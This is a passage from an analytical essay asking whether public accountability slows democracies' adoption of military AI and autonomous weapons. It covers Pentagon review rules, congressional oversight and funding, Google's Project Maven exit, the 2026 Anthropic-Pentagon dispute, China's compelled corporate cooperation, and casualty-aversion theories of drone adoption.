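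Many systems do not need this senior review. It does not apply to weapons that attack only targets a human has selected, or to supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

There is no public case of the review stopping a weapon. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy did not rule out any particular weapon. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 revision might help developers, because it added a flowchart and a working group to guide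 them through the process but no major new limits.

The review may still have stopped some weapons without the public knowing. Officers may have dropped ideas because three senior signatures looked too hard to get, and a rejected proposal would probably be secret. Even so, a weapon dropped or rejected because of the review would be weak evidence that accountability to the public handicaps democracies. Officials wrote the rule and apply it among themselves, and they have their own reasons to want weapons that don't fire on American troops, so the review might work in much the same way if no voter had heard of it.

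Congress has required reports on the process but has not given itself the power to stop it, so a committee that objects has to use the budget or seek a new law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of defense must tell the defence committees within 30 days if the directive changes, report to them each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. The waiver requirement became law only with the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

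### A rewrite in 90 days

The president is now pressing for changes to the directive that would speed up adoption. His June 2026 memorandum set a 90-day deadline for an update, which fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. DefenseScoop's September and December reports on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare do not mention a finished rewrite, though that is weak evidence that it is late.

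Some legislators objected to the pace. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain by 26 June how the new version of the policy would keep autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. In his letter, Gallego (2026) also warned that an accident could lead allies to withdraw access to bases or airspace, and that enemies might therefore try to trigger one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". His arguments were about military effectiveness, and a letter from one senator cannot force the Pentagon to slow down.

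The draft of the annual defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would turn the directive's review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a log of failures and near misses, and no AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Democrats wrote most of this text, and the Republican majority accepted it.

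These rules would add work, and a future administration could no longer drop them without Congress. But in the same draft the senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so they seem to want both safeguards and more weapons. A separate House provision would require guidelines for decision-support systems that help plan attacks or recommend targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The act was not yet final on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for stronger limits in it.

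### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The senators' draft also called for a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems under a four-star general, according to Novelly (2026), *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Hegseth had already told the House Armed Services Committee on 29 April that the Pentagon would soon announce a lower-level command for autonomous warfare within an existing one. On 29 June, less than three weeks after the Senate committee finished its draft, he put nearly all military drone programmes under one office, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*.

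Hegseth announced the full Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to combine buying drones with using them, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt the machines quickly. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to set it up. Hegseth also promised new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. The administration and the senators who oversee it had thus both proposed a robotics command within months of each other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the legislature holds the military back.

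Funding is the most vulnerable part of the US effort. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops much of this technology. That was some 240 times the roughly $226 million the group had previously received. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) found that nearly all of the new money depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster.

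Senators who control ordinary defence spending disliked this approach from the start. In June they were already casting doubt on another defence reconciliation bill (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). By late October the new autonomous command had the same problem as the weapons group, because its start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

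The appropriators most recently acted on a different programme, the Golden Dome missile shield. In November a Republican-led committee cut the president's $17 billion request for it in a draft bill and said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee objected to how the administration pays for its plans, and the same objection would apply to the command.

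Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pressing on. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for consulting Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and nominating a commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation by law, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said in June that if funding through reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

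If the bill fails, the command may well start late or small because of Congress. Supporters of the handicap claim could fairly count that as a disadvantage of answering to a legislature, since an authoritarian ruler does not need 51 votes to fund a new command. But it would not show that public unease about autonomous weapons slows their adoption, because the dispute is about budget procedure, which causes the same problem for shipbuilding and munitions.

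### What overseers are allowed to see

Germany's budget committee could hold up the Heron because it knew about the contract. Legislators often know much less about secret operations. Malik and colleagues examined what oversight bodies in six democracies could lawfully learn about an autonomous cyber weapon, meaning software that can start an attack without a person approving it at the time. They asked whether each body could receive a report within 72 hours of the decision to use such a weapon.

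They first scored the bodies on five features, such as legal access to secret material, the power to compel evidence and the right to publish findings. Five of the six had some legal access to secrets and could meet in private. But most of the laws exclude particular operations that are about to start or have just begun, and a report on a decision to use a weapon concerns such an operation.

| Oversight body | Access to secrets in general | Obstacle to a report on a particular operation |
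|---|---|---|
| United States: congressional intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes past, current and proposed operations |
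| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Partly, since the government can refuse | The panel oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | The committee has no legal right to operational briefings |

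Malik and colleagues conclude that, of the six, at most the American one could lawfully receive the report. They think the pattern reflects a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets and legislators agreed not to second-guess ongoing operations.

Even the American committees would miss many operations. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a named person. But if the military runs a cyber attack under its own authority and not as covert action, the law requires only a quarterly briefing covering all such activity. So a cyber weapon that chooses its own targets can fall outside the Pentagon's directive and be used without prompt notice to Congress.

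The scoring is limited because the researchers coded the laws themselves, without a second human team. Three separate runs of a language model produced the same main result, that only the American committees clearly qualify, but they matched the researchers' scores exactly on only 53% of the cells. The choice of bodies also affects the scores. Germany's panel scores badly partly because it does not oversee the armed forces. The Bundestag's defence committee does, but it is not among the six bodies scored.

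The study also claims that no legislature has ever reviewed a decision to use an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon was used. It examines only three operations: one Russian, one Chinese, and Stuxnet. It says no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet beforehand. That may be right, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out a secret briefing.

The study's most important limit as evidence on the handicap claim is that it covers the use of weapons, not their purchase. A committee that cannot hear about an operation may still vote on the budget of the agency that runs it. The notice that Malik and colleagues propose would come after the decision to attack and would include no power to stop the attack. A minister could also postpone the committee's review until the operation was over. Their reform would make governments explain themselves but would probably cause very little delay.

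### When the overseers cannot understand the machine

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who was a legal adviser to the National Security Council under President Biden, describes a further problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are one black box, because secrecy hides what they do from most legislators, judges and citizens. Many AI systems are another, because even their users cannot fully explain how they reach a result. When an agency uses such a system in secret, each problem makes the other worse.

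Oversight of secret work relies on a small number of people with clearances who question officials for the public. They can ask why an analyst named a building as a target and judge whether the answer makes sense. If the analyst relied on software that neither the analyst nor the overseer understands, a clearance won't help the overseer learn the reasons. Deeks worries that the agencies' own lawyers and inspectors, who do much of the checking, will have the same difficulty. In a 2023 essay for the website Lawfare, she suggested regulating some of these systems like covert action, which the law requires the president to approve and report to Congress.

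Opacity can also make adoption harder. Commanders may refuse to use a machine if they can't tell why it chose a target, and military lawyers may refuse to approve it. But those refusals would come from inside the military, and officers in an authoritarian army could have the same doubts.

Deeks is concerned about unnoticed abuses and mistakes, not the speed of adoption. But if oversight of secret military AI is as weak as Deeks, and Malik and colleagues, think, it can hardly be slowing democracies' adoption of such systems. Legislators cannot refuse money for a programme they don't know about, and voters cannot punish a minister for it.

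Even when a program is secret, officials may hold back because they expect a leak, as they could after Stuxnet became public. Exposure can also provoke a harsher reaction than early disclosure would have. Secrecy therefore doesn't remove accountability entirely, but it makes accountability's effect on adoption much less certain than in a case like the Heron.

Public accountability should therefore slow the systems that legislators can see, such as large aircraft with their own contracts and missiles, much more than those they can't. Autonomy is often hard for legislators to see because it can arrive as new software in a drone the military already owns. Under the American directive, that change would need new signatures, but only from Pentagon officials.

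## Can companies and their employees hold up a democratic military?

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from private companies, and a company can refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms. Two American companies have done so in public. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. Other companies took over the work both times. The refusals probably delayed the work by less than a year in Google's case and by a few months at most in Anthropic's.

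A company answers to its owners, customers and staff, so it may refuse to build a weapon that most voters want, or build one that most oppose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed this point in his dispute with Anthropic, writing that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces.

Refusals still depend on freedoms that authoritarian states restrict. Google's employees could organise a petition, talk to reporters and resign without risking prison, and Anthropic could sue the defense secretary. If refusals delayed democracies a lot, that would be a disadvantage of being an open society rather than of answering to voters.

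### Google leaves Project Maven

Robert Work set up Project Maven, the drone-video programme, in April 2017. Google joined that September through a subcontract reportedly worth at least $9 million. The press revealed its role in March 2018, and in April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in "the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work.

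Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing ties to American intelligence agencies, took over much of the work in 2019. Maven then grew far beyond the work Google had done. By February 2024 American officers were using its software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That May Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which shows data from many sensors on one screen. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in 2025.

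Google gave nine months' notice and kept working in the meantime, so the military did not suddenly lose the software. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed any missed deadline on Google. But Google was one of the best AI companies, and new engineers needed time to learn the project, so its successors may have made slower progress for a while. Nobody can observe what Google would have built had it stayed, but a reasonable estimate is that its departure delayed one part of the programme by up to about a year, if at all.

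Google itself returned to military work. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which suggests that protesters had lost much of their leverage. In February 2025 it removed the pledge against weapons from its principles, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. By May 2026 it was supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

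### Anthropic keeps two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, since 2024. The dispute over it is unusually well documented because a judge had both sides' emails and memos. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but permitted much else, including offensive cyber operations. Both limits existed only in the written terms, since Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor switch it off.

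The Pentagon had accepted these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

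Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, set out the government's case in a memo of 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also accused it of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to the limits. A commander would have good reason to dislike this. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations, and the government dropped its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models.

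Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's worries "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either blacklist it or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company the same day. On 3 March he formally declared it a supply-chain risk, a status meant for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Yet on 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language,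 writing that "we are very close here".

According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), Hegseth had used two separate laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. The courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a company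 that refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed three pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the second designation stands. Even if Anthropic won completely, the military would not have to accept its terms, since Judge Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

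### How long the military waited for a replacement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). SpaceX brought Grok, the model of its xAI division. The agreement covers "any lawful use", the term Anthropic had refused (Curry, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, 2026). Smaller companies also gained, as generals and investors suddenly began calling defence AI start-ups (Stone, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026).

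Claude stayed available while the military switched. A Pentagon memo of 5 March allowed 180 days for the switch, and that period ended at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that everything in the Maven Smart System had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the final withdrawal more than a month past the deadline.

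Both men had reasons to say it went well, since Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, and Palantir sells the Maven system. The missed deadline suggests that some systems were hard to move. But the old model can keep running until the new one works, so a slow withdrawal doesn't interrupt service. The delay for decision-support systems was therefore probably between zero and a few months. The switch also took staff time, but nobody has published how much. For autonomous weapons the delay was probably zero, since no publicly known weapon was waiting for Claude.

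Even this small burden was partly the government's choice. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude under the old limits, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers if it preferred.

The Pentagon's own computer systems may have held its staff back more. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, which could not run AI agents, connect to other software or read email. This is one person's impression, but the portal would have had the same shortcomings with any company's model. Its users had mainly Google's Gemini until 31 August, when it added ChatGPT and Grok, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

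### Can the military rely on someone else saying yes?

Critics of Anthropic argue that the harm from refusals goes beyond months of delay. Only a few companies make the best AI models. If one withdraws, soldiers may have to use something worse, and an enemy whose companies cannot refuse will not have that problem. A supplier that keeps a veto also makes planning harder, because nobody knows what it will object to next. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one that becomes essential to the military and then keeps control over lawful uses. Hegseth also points out that voters elected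 the government, not Amodei.

Thayer makes a good argument against relying on a single supplier. Michael also told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. A company has a veto only while the military has no alternative supplier. When several suppliers offer similar quality, a company that refuses mostly loses revenue to a competitor. Michael said that users of the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, though he was hardly neutral.

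The military could fail to replace one supplier with another if one company drew far ahead of the others, or if engineers at all the leading companies refused together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026, but both companies still signed with the Pentagon. The new suppliers may also have kept some limits. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) objects that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about limits in any of the contracts. If OpenAI or Google has kept an undisclosed limit, the military may face the same dispute again.

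Companies have delayed the Pentagon longer by disputing contracts than by refusing them. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft for JEDI, a cloud-computing project worth up to $10 billion that was meant to support military AI. Amazon, the losing bidder, sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the project in July 2021. It did not award the replacement contracts until December 2022. Google had dropped out of the bidding in 2018, partly because of its AI principles, but this did not delay the project.

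Punishing a company that refuses Pentagon demands could deter others from military work. Anthropic warns in its petition to the full court that American companies could face such punishment, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The argument serves Anthropic's interests, but a company with mostly civilian customers might well decide that military work is not worth the risk. The list of willing suppliers has grown so far, so any deterrent effect is either small or still to come.

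### Control against competence

The political scientists Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state cannot get the most competence and the most control from private experts at the same time. The experts are most competent when they work freely, but the state wants control so that they neither put in a half-hearted effort nor use the technology in ways it dislikes. Tight rules reduce the benefit of hiring experts, while loose rules leave the state dependent on people it does not command.

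In Johansen and Kruck's theory, fast technological change pushes a state to give experts freedom, while strong rivalry with other states pushes it to take control. Together, the two pressures produce four approaches, and Johansen and Kruck find each in a different period of American policy on autonomous weapons.

| | Moderate rivalry with other states | Strong rivalry with other states |
|---|---|---|
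| **Moderate technological change** | Government and companies build expertise together (1990s) | Government builds its own expertise (mid to late 2010s) |
| **Fast technological change** | Companies mostly regulate themselves (2000s to mid-2010s) | Government hires companies under strict, binding rules (early 2020s) |

No approach lasts, because each one leaves officials unhappy about what they gave up. In the late 2010s, for example, the Pentagon tried to build more of its own AI expertise but struggled to attract skilled people, who could earn more elsewhere.

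Johansen and Kruck published their theory before the Anthropic dispute became public, but it fits the dispute well. Rivalry with China was strong, AI was changing fast, and the government imposed a binding clause with a severe penalty. The theory also predicts that a state will lose some access to expertise when it imposes strict rules, and the Pentagon did lose Claude.

The theory explains Google's case less well. The Pentagon let Google walk away in 2018 without penalty, which fits the theory only if technology was changing at a moderate pace then. Johansen and Kruck say that it was, mainly because the number of AI patents had levelled off. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented in those years, and OpenAI found in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. The number of alternative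 suppliers may matter as much as the two pressures in the theory. Competition gives a government some control over companies without making any of them less competent, and a government can treat one company harshly if others are ready to replace it.

### What China gains from companies that cannot refuse

Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse military work. A 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. The Communist Party has branches inside most large private companies, and a policy called military-civil fusion draws those companies into defence work. Employees who circulated a petition like the one at Google would take a serious personal risk.

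Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?*, an essay critical of military AI, concedes that democracy is slow by design and that this probably puts illiberal states ahead in the AI race, but it gives no example of a system that an illiberal state fielded first. Showing that compulsion helps would require a case in which the Chinese military got something better or earlier because a company could not refuse, and there seems to be no such public case. Johansen and Kruck studied only the United States, so they cannot supply one.

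Armed robot dogs allow a rough comparison between the United States and China. In October 2022 six robot makers, including the American company Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, publicly pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers in Cambodia exercising with a robot dog that carried a rifle and looked like one of Unitree's, though Unitree has said it does not sell to the military. The same month, reports appeared that US Marines were testing armed robot dogs from Ghost Robotics, an American company that had not signed the pledge. The pledge did not keep armed robot dogs from either country, and the Chinese military had no obvious lead.

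The Chinese military also gets good technology without forcing anyone to supply it. In 2024 researchers linked to it described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in China.

State control may have drawbacks in China too. A law can make a company sign a contract, but it is harder to make the company assign its best engineers, so the result may be the half-hearted effort that Johansen and Kruck describe. Companies with customers abroad have reason to keep military work small or hidden, because the United States sanctions suppliers to the Chinese military. In late 2020 the Chinese government began a crackdown on the country's largest technology companies that helped wipe more than a trillion dollars off their market value. Nobody has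 shown that this slowed military AI, and corruption in China's armed forces would make any such effect hard to isolate. Secrecy hides Chinese successes as well as failures, so the lack of evidence for an advantage doesn't prove there is none.

The American cases suggest a limit on the size of that advantage. If refusals delayed part of one US programme by less than a year and another by a few months, a country without refusals gains about that much time. This estimate leaves out companies that never bid for military work because their staff would object. No cancelled contract shows their absence, which could set the military back more than both public disputes together.

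## Does answering to voters also push governments towards machines?

Public accountability can speed up the adoption of military machines as well as slow it. Voters tend to turn against a war when their own soldiers die in it, so elected leaders have a reason to send machines instead. Authoritarian rulers also have a reason to use machines, because machines do not mutiny. Data on the spread of armed drones fit both motives. After 2010, non-democracies became much more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones, but the best explanation is that China began selling them, not that voters in democracies objected.

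### Voters who dislike casualties

Casualty aversion is the tendency of publics, and of leaders who depend on them, to withdraw support from a war as their own soldiers die. The political scientist John Mueller measured it in 1973 for the wars in Korea and Vietnam. American support for each war fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties rose tenfold, so the first few hundred casualties reduced support about as much as the next few thousand.

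Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, used casualty aversion to explain why democracies had adopted uncrewed systems so eagerly. They started from the theory of democratic peace, which holds that democracies rarely fight one another. Immanuel Kant gave one reason in 1795, when he wrote that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it would be "very cautious" about starting one. Sauer and Schörnig argued that if a weapon makes war cheap and safe for their own side, citizens may accept wars they would once have refused.

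Cheaper weapons appeal to elected leaders, who would rather spend money on things that win votes and who face legislators and auditors looking for waste. Casualties worry these leaders more than cost does. A democratic public will accept heavy losses in a war for national survival, but in a "war of choice", such as a humanitarian intervention, deaths soon look pointless, and a government may halt operations before they achieve anything. Democracies also tend to take the laws of war more seriously, which gives them a reason to want weapons that spare civilians. Sauer and Schörnig concede that this restraint holds only while a democracy is winning the war and losing few of its own soldiers.

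A government in this position can hire private military companies, or bomb from the air while local allies fight on the ground, but both have had mixed results. It can also fire cruise missiles from a safe distance, but their large warheads kill bystanders. A drone like the Reaper seemed to solve all these problems. It was supposed to cost less than a crewed jet, no pilot could die in it, and it could circle for hours until the target was alone. Sauer and Schörnig doubt much of this. For example, a single Predator or Reaper could need as many as 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and to handle its images. But believing in the advantages was enough to make leaders want the drones.

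This belief made some democracies hurry. According to Sauer and Schörnig, NATO countries that wanted to protect troops already in the field used drones that would have counted as immature by earlier standards, and lost many of them to malfunctions. The wish to save soldiers made these countries fast and careless, contrary to the handicap claim's prediction that accountable governments will be slow and careful.

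A purchase during the Iraq war shows more directly how accountability can hurry governments in this way. In April 2007 USA Today reported that Marines in a new type of heavily armoured truck had survived about 300 roadside bombs without a death. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, read the article and made the truck the Pentagon's top purchasing priority the next month. The military had thousands of them in Iraq within about a year and a half, although many officers thought them a waste of money that could be spent preparing for future wars. But the trucks still carried soldiers, and governments that want to avoid casualties may choose thicker armour or an early withdrawal as easily as a robot.

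### Twenty-four of 34 countries

To show that democracies were leading, Sauer and Schörnig counted 34 countries that *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces, listed in 2011 as having medium or heavy drones. They then checked each country's score in Polity IV, an index that runs from −10 for the strictest autocracies to 10 for the fullest democracies. Twenty-four scored 6 or higher, the usual threshold for a democracy.

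Democracies made up 71% of the 34 countries with large drones, but a little under 60% of all countries were democracies at the time, with Polity scores of 6 or above. Picking 34 countries at random would have given about 19 or 20 democracies, and chance could fairly easily produce the four or five extra. Rich countries are also more likely both to be democracies and to own large drones. The count includes unarmed surveillance drones, and only three countries had armed ones when it was made.

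Sauer and Schörnig anticipated the point about wealth. They argue that even the US defence budget has limits, and that in 2004 the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, while it invested in drones that were slower and easier to detect. They conclude that something besides wealth and a love of advanced technology must have made drones attractive. That may well be true of the Army, though the Comanche was also late and very expensive. But one American decision can't explain why 24 democracies bought drones. The count is best read as evidence that democratic publics did not stop their governments from buying them.

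The last step of the argument, from piloted drones to autonomous ones, depends much less on voters. Sauer and Schörnig expect that once machines on both sides act very quickly, having a human approve each decision will become a serious disadvantage, so armies will remove the human. This pressure comes from the enemy's speed, so it would affect China as much as the United States, even if no voter cared about casualties. Their theory therefore gives democracies a special reason to want uncrewed weapons, but no special reason to make them autonomous.

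Uncrewed weapons can weaken the accountability to voters that encourages governments to adopt them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress to authorise the air campaign in Libya, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and ran little risk of casualties. If that reasoning spreads, a legislature that encourages drones to save soldiers' lives will have less say over where the government uses them.

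### Who pays and who is spared

The American political scientist Jonathan Caverley reached a similar conclusion by looking at taxes. In his 2014 book *Democratic Militarism*, he asked what kind of army the median voter would want, meaning the voter with as many people richer than them as poorer. A party usually needs this voter to win a majority, so democratic governments tend to do what this voter wants.

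In most countries a small number of very rich people pull the average income well above the median. The median voter therefore pays less than an equal share of any tax that rises with income. The danger of dying in a war does not rise with income in the same way. The median voter therefore benefits when an army uses more equipment and fewer soldiers, because richer people pay for most of the equipment, while the median voter bears a full share of the danger.

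Suppose, for example, that a country of five voters can replace some of its soldiers with machines for $20,000, raised by taxing everyone at the same rate. The machines would reduce each voter's risk of having to fight by the same amount, and each voter values that reduction at $3,000.

| Income | Share of the tax | Tax for the machines | Value of the risk avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
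| $20,000 | 6.7% | $1,333 | $3,000 | $1,667 |
| $30,000 | 10% | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $40,000 (median) | 13.3% | $2,667 | $3,000 | $333 |
| $60,000 | 20% | $4,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| $150,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $3,000 | −$7,000 |

The machines cost $20,000 and are worth only $15,000 in total to the five voters. But three of the five gain more than they pay, so the country buys them. If all five earned $60,000, each would have to pay $4,000 to avoid a risk when avoiding it is worth only $3,000 to them, and nobody would vote for the machines. In this model, more inequality increases demand for machines, and a government that answered only to its richest citizen would keep using soldiers instead.

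Caverley applied the model to Britain's empire after the country widened the vote in the 19th century, to the United States in Vietnam, and to Israel. He argues that the American military relied on heavy firepower in Vietnam because the average voter preferred it to sending more soldiers, even though it worked badly against guerrillas. A democracy could similarly please its voters by adopting autonomous weapons early, but fight less well as a result.

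The model fits today's armies less well than conscript ones. In a country with a volunteer army, most voters run no risk of having to fight, so they gain little when machines replace soldiers. They still pay soldiers' wages through taxes, but the rich pay most of those taxes. Governments can also borrow for a war and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt, which makes both soldiers and machines look cheap. The model also covers equipment in general, so it explains why a democracy might want bombers, tanks or drones, but not whether the drones will choose their own targets. Autonomy matters here mainly because it could remove much of the large crew that a Reaper drone needs.

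### Machines do not mutiny

Authoritarian rulers have less reason than elected leaders to fear voters, but more reason to fear that their soldiers will disobey. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government found other units to do it, but a ruler cannot count on that. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) argues that drones would reduce this risk. A crackdown by drone needs far fewer people who are willing to shoot their fellow citizens than a crackdown by soldiers on the street, and the ruler can choose the most loyal people and supervise them from one place.

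Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the three, made the point more broadly in *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. He said that drones give leaders more centralised control over force, so they attract leaders who distrust their own military. Michael Horowitz extended this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, writing that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place" and would therefore like to hand some military decisions to algorithms. Robert Work put forward a similar hypothesis in 2015.

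The logic is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The researchers infer the motive from the number of autocrats who seek armed drones, but autocrats may want them for the same reasons as other leaders, such as fighting insurgents. Fear of a coup might also discourage adoption. Although machines do not mutiny, the people who program and repair them can, and a few officers who control the software could seize a force that they would once have needed thousands of accomplices to take. A ruler who fears a coup might therefore want autonomous weapons but hesitate to put many of them under any one commander. Precautions against coups may also leave armies bad at using new equipment.

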